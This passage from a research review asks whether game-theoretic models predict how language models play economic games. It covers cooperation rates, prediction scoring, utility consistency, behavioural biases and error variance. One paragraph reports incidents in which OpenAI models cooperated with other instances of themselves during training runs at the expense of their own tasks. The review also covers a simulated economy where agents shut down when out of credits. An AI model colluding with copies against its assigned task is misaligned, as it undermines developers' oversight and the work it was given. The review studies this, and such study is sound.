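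*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-earning half of the agents in a giving game survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Such a rise can be hard to attribute to selection, because a model that tends to make each new strategy slightly more generous would produce one even without selection. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition to its own design.

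### What in training could cause the differences

Developers' tuning is a plausible cause of the differences, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. Liu and colleagues made Mistral-7B cooperate more by training it on examples of cooperative reasoning. Nobody has shown that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI produced their models' behaviour this way, deliberately or by accident. Pretraining data, reasoning training and model size could also be causes.

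Affonso's main evidence on training comes from the models' written explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned fairness 4.7 times per thousand words and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times, which Affonso considers consistent with Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles. But explanations of a choice to cooperate will naturally mention fairness. Affonso also compared the wording of the explanations using a score that approaches 1 if each developer's models resemble one another much more than they resemble other developers' models. Across all developers, the score was 0.001. Anthropic's models formed a group, averaging 0.48, but OpenAI's averaged −0.60, meaning they were closer to other companies' models than to each other.

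This suggests that knowing the developer helps predict cooperation for some companies' models but not others. Anthropic's four larger models, from two generations, cooperated at nearly the same rate, so a shared training method could well be responsible. OpenAI's models cooperated at rates from 1.5% to 53.7%. If tuning explains these rates, either OpenAI changed its tuning substantially between releases or the same tuning affects small and large models differently. In the information-sharing task described earlier, general capability, as measured by chatbot rankings, didn't predict how much models helped.

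Connecting cooperation to training also requires knowing why a model cooperates. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with other instances during training runs, often to the detriment of their own tasks. The models may have valued the group's success, or they may have helped because the other instances shared their goals. An experimenter could test this by giving a copy of the model a reward that conflicts with the model's own. The model should keep helping the copy if it values the group's success, but stop if it was helping only because they shared goals.

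Perrault and Wilder tried designs of this kind on frontier models in a simulated economy. Each instance pays 10 credits a round for computing power and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In one scenario, the model starts with 9 credits and another model with 20, and it divides the tasks, and so the payments, between them. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that changing the task's description or the role it suggested could change a model's behaviour dramatically. They therefore don't expect results from one setting to predict behaviour in another.

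## Whether classical models predict better as capability grows

If a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, a theory that predicts play from the payoffs alone would be especially useful. On the optimiser view, such predictions should become more accurate as models become more capable. Average cooperation rates can't test this, so it is better to write down a prediction and score it by the probability it gave to what the model did.

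### Scoring a prediction

Take the earlier game in which Top pays the row player 4 against Left and 2 against Right, Bottom pays 1 and 3, and Right is the column player's dominant strategy. Suppose a language model plays the row player 100 times and picks Bottom 70 times. If a prediction gave Bottom a probability of q, its score is

score = q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3

The score is the nth root of the product of the probabilities given to all n observed choices. It is the typical probability per choice, so higher is better.

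| Prediction | Probability of Bottom | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with 5% errors | 95% | 0.39 |
| Level 1, with 5% errors | 5% | 0.12 |
| Quantal response to Right, λ = 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| Frequency in earlier runs | 70% | 0.54 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.50 |

The Nash prediction gets the more common choice right but scores worse than a coin flip, because it predicts 5 errors and there are 30. With no allowance for errors, it would score zero. The frequency prediction does well but requires earlier runs of the same game, while the others require only the payoffs and an assumed error rate or λ.

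Researchers usually fit the parameters of behavioural models to data, and a flexible model can fit noise. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) therefore fitted each model to one part of the data and tested it on another, using ten data sets of people playing two-player games. Nash equilibrium predicted worse than the behavioural models, and the best of the established behavioural models combined quantal errors with level-k reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the fitted average number of reasoning steps was between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the 1.5 that its inventors recommended.

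Some choices are hard to predict even with the right theory. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore scores models by completeness, where 0% means predicting that all actions are equally likely and 100% means predicting as well as possible. For people's first plays, the cognitive hierarchy model was 43.6% complete. A model in which people respond noisily to a random opponent (level 1 with quantal errors) was 72.7% complete, and adding higher levels raised this only to 72.9%. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) found that predictions improved much further with a four-weight formula for how people play when they don't think about the opponent.

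### Scores for language models

The experiments described so far mostly report average choices, but some include enough detail to calculate scores. Zheng and colleagues described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in two ways. In one prompt they stated that there would be a single round, and in the other that the chance of another round was zero. The table shows how a prediction of 95% defection would have scored.

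| Model | Cooperation, single round | Score | Cooperation, zero chance of another | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 0.50 | 31% | 0.38 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0.95 | 3% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 0.66 | 3% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 0.31 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 (reasoning) | 25% | 0.46 | 63% | 0.15 |

The classical prediction is very accurate for o1 and R1. It is more accurate for Claude 3.7 than for Claude 3.5, but still worse than a coin flip. Each rate seems to come from only about 32 decisions, so small differences could be due to chance. The effect of wording on Claude 3.5 is too large to be chance, though, and no theory based only on payoffs can predict it. People cooperated about 10% of the time with either wording.

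The equilibrium prediction did badly in the same study's rock-paper-scissors games. Zheng and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium was to choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. People and models chose all three about equally often. For a player who does that, the equilibrium prediction scores 0.31, while treating all moves as equally likely scores 0.33. Moves also depended on the previous round's result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people, so a predictor that used past results could have done better than either prediction.

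Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, built predictors of that kind. They compared 411 people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable habits. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages 0.67 points a round. If a program makes a predictable move 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two moves, a player who learns the pattern can average 2.65 points a round.

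The frontier models won more often than people did and played closer to best response, but the Nash equilibrium predicted their moves no better. It gives every move a probability of one third, so it scores 0.33 for every player. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, found better predictors. Its best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned from past payoffs and tracked the opponent, but the Gemini program's tracking was more sophisticated.

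*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* proposes that models keep to one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. If they did, a predictor fitted to the early rounds would also work in later ones. That may hold for Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game, but a player with a fixed level couldn't learn to exploit so many different programs.

### Fewer errors, worse predictions

A prediction based on a model's payoffs can get worse even as the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the model described earlier, which gives its partner's points 0.8 of the weight of its own, plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If it expects its partner to cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth 4.7 to it and defecting is worth 3.4. The table shows what happens as its precision, λ, rises.

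| λ | Cooperation | Mistakes by its own goal | Score, 95% defection predicted | Score, true goal and λ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 79% | 21% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Fitting λ to the data doesn't solve the problem. Defecting always gives the model more points, so a quantal response formula based on points alone can never predict more than 50% cooperation. The best fit is λ = 0 in every row. A researcher would conclude that this model chooses at random, even when it pursues its goal almost perfectly.

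### Four sources of prediction error

| Why a prediction fails | Example | Should capability help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in calculation | The model misses a dominant strategy | Yes |
| Wrong assumption about goals | The model cares about its partner's points | Not necessarily, and it can make the prediction worse |
| Several equilibria | Two players expect different conventions | Not by itself |
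| Variation between runs | The same prompt produces different moves | Only where one move is clearly best |

Classical predictions may do so well for frontier models told to win chips because an assumption about a model's goal is less likely to be wrong when the prompt states the goal.

### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

The classical model doesn't require selfishness, but it does require stable, consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they preferred. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ²:

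P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so a prediction that they always do this would fail in more than a third of cases.

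These were stated preferences, and the models' choices had no consequences for them. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent rather than inconsistent. They plotted most results against scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the trends concern general capability more than size alone.

A model's preferences can be consistent and still differ from the ones a predictor would assume. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also came closer to discounting future money the way people do, valuing a reward n months away at roughly 1/(1 + kn) of its value today. Someone who discounts this way with k = 0.1 prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, but prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. The standard theory of repeated games uses a constant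 discount rate, which rules out such reversals.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger models were more rational in one respect and less rational in another. They tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 16 questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people, asking each question 100 times. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

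The other six questions concerned preferences, and the larger and newer models answered these less rationally. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like, irrational answers to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. In one question, a player receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In another, the player receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

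Bini and colleagues suggest that more training data and computing power improve models' beliefs, while training on human feedback makes their preferences more human, but they didn't test either explanation. Many of the questions are famous, so larger models may also have memorized the typical human answer better. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no reasoning training. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI hasn't published the size of either.

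The belief result extended to a forecasting task. The models saw a chart of a series in which each value was a fraction ρ of the last one plus noise. If ρ is 0.4 and the last value is 50, the best forecast is 20. The smaller models forecast as if ρ were larger than it was, as people do. The larger models were close to correct when forecasting the next value, but made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead.

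Telling models to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility raised rational answers by only 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a summary of well-known human biases, with a warning to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29% on the three questions tested.

Larger models followed expected utility theory more closely in Mazeika and colleagues' study, but less closely in Bini and colleagues' study. Both findings can be true, because psychologists designed the preference questions in the second study to expose the effects of wording. A model can rank ordinary outcomes consistently and still treat a loss differently from an equivalent missed gain. In a game, such a model might predict its opponent's moves well and still depart from the classical prediction when the prompt describes payoffs as losses.

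### Training a model to have a known goal

If the errors come from a wrong assumption about the model's goals, classical predictions should improve once researchers train the assumed goal into the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried this with GPT-4o, which cooperated more than a self-interested player would and responded little to changes in payoffs. They solved versions of the prisoner's dilemma, trust game and ultimatum game for two kinds of player, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each player's solutions and the reasoning behind them.

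One copy learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned a moral goal based on Kant's idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. In the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's original version, such a player values an action at

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone did the same

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, so the player cooperates if κ is above one half.

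Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices as one of two competing firms, a task outside the training data.

| Model | Prompt encouraged collusion | Prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above equilibrium |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above equilibrium | At equilibrium |
| Moral version | Above equilibrium, but lowest of the three | Well below equilibrium |

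Here "equilibrium" means the price when the firms compete only once. That price correctly predicted what the self-interested version charged under the competitive prompt. The higher prices under the other prompt aren't necessarily mistakes, because when firms compete repeatedly, many higher prices can also be equilibria if undercutting a rival would start a price war. The prompt may have influenced which equilibrium the models expected.

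The moral version's low prices are harder to explain, because its formula implies prices above equilibrium. A firm that asks what it would earn if both firms charged the same price should prefer the monopoly price. The model may have learned a broader idea of fairness that includes customers. If so, researchers can't assume that a model will behave as their formula predicts in a new setting, even when they chose its goal.

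### Random and systematic errors

Some errors are the same every time, while others vary between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated them with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

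Models' errors were more random on questions where they reasoned longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question into longer and shorter halves. Accuracy was similar, but the longer answers varied more. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify several. The difference could then come from the questions rather than the models. Setting a larger thinking budget is a better test of cause, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

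As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Part of the increase in randomness could come simply from larger models making fewer mistakes. If a model gives the wrong answer to a two-option question with probability p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − p. A model that improves from 40% wrong to 10% wrong therefore goes from 0.6 to 0.9.

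RobertM similarly objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model with almost no errors can count as highly incoherent. RobertM also argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three main comparisons show the opposite. But one of those two was a survey of people's opinions about intelligence and coherence, and the other used small models trained to imitate an optimisation program. The comparison of ordinary language models gave mixed results.

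A commenter on RobertM's post raised a problem that matters more for games. A player who correctly uses a mixed strategy will make different moves in different runs, so a measure based on a single right answer counts good play as incoherent. This doesn't invalidate Hägele and colleagues' results, because their main tasks had definite targets, but it means that variation between runs can't serve as a general measure of poor strategy.

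Random variation limits how well anyone can predict a single choice, but averages are easier to predict. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. A wrong assumption about goals is a bias, so averaging more runs won't remove it. They also argue that if more capable models become both less random and better at pursuing their training objective, the remaining errors will come mostly from flaws in the objective.

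### What people expect of model opponents

A person's best response to a language model depends on what that person expects it to do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game for money in groups of three. Their average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models.

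Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that all players would share the prize. The students always faced other people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models only because they had thought about the game longer. In the three sessions where students had more practice before the relevant game against people, the difference in average guesses was 4.1 and no longer significant, although guesses of 0 were still more common against the models.

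The students expected lower guesses from these models, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who guess 50. For example, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students' expectations would fit later reasoning models better, since those guess much closer to 0.
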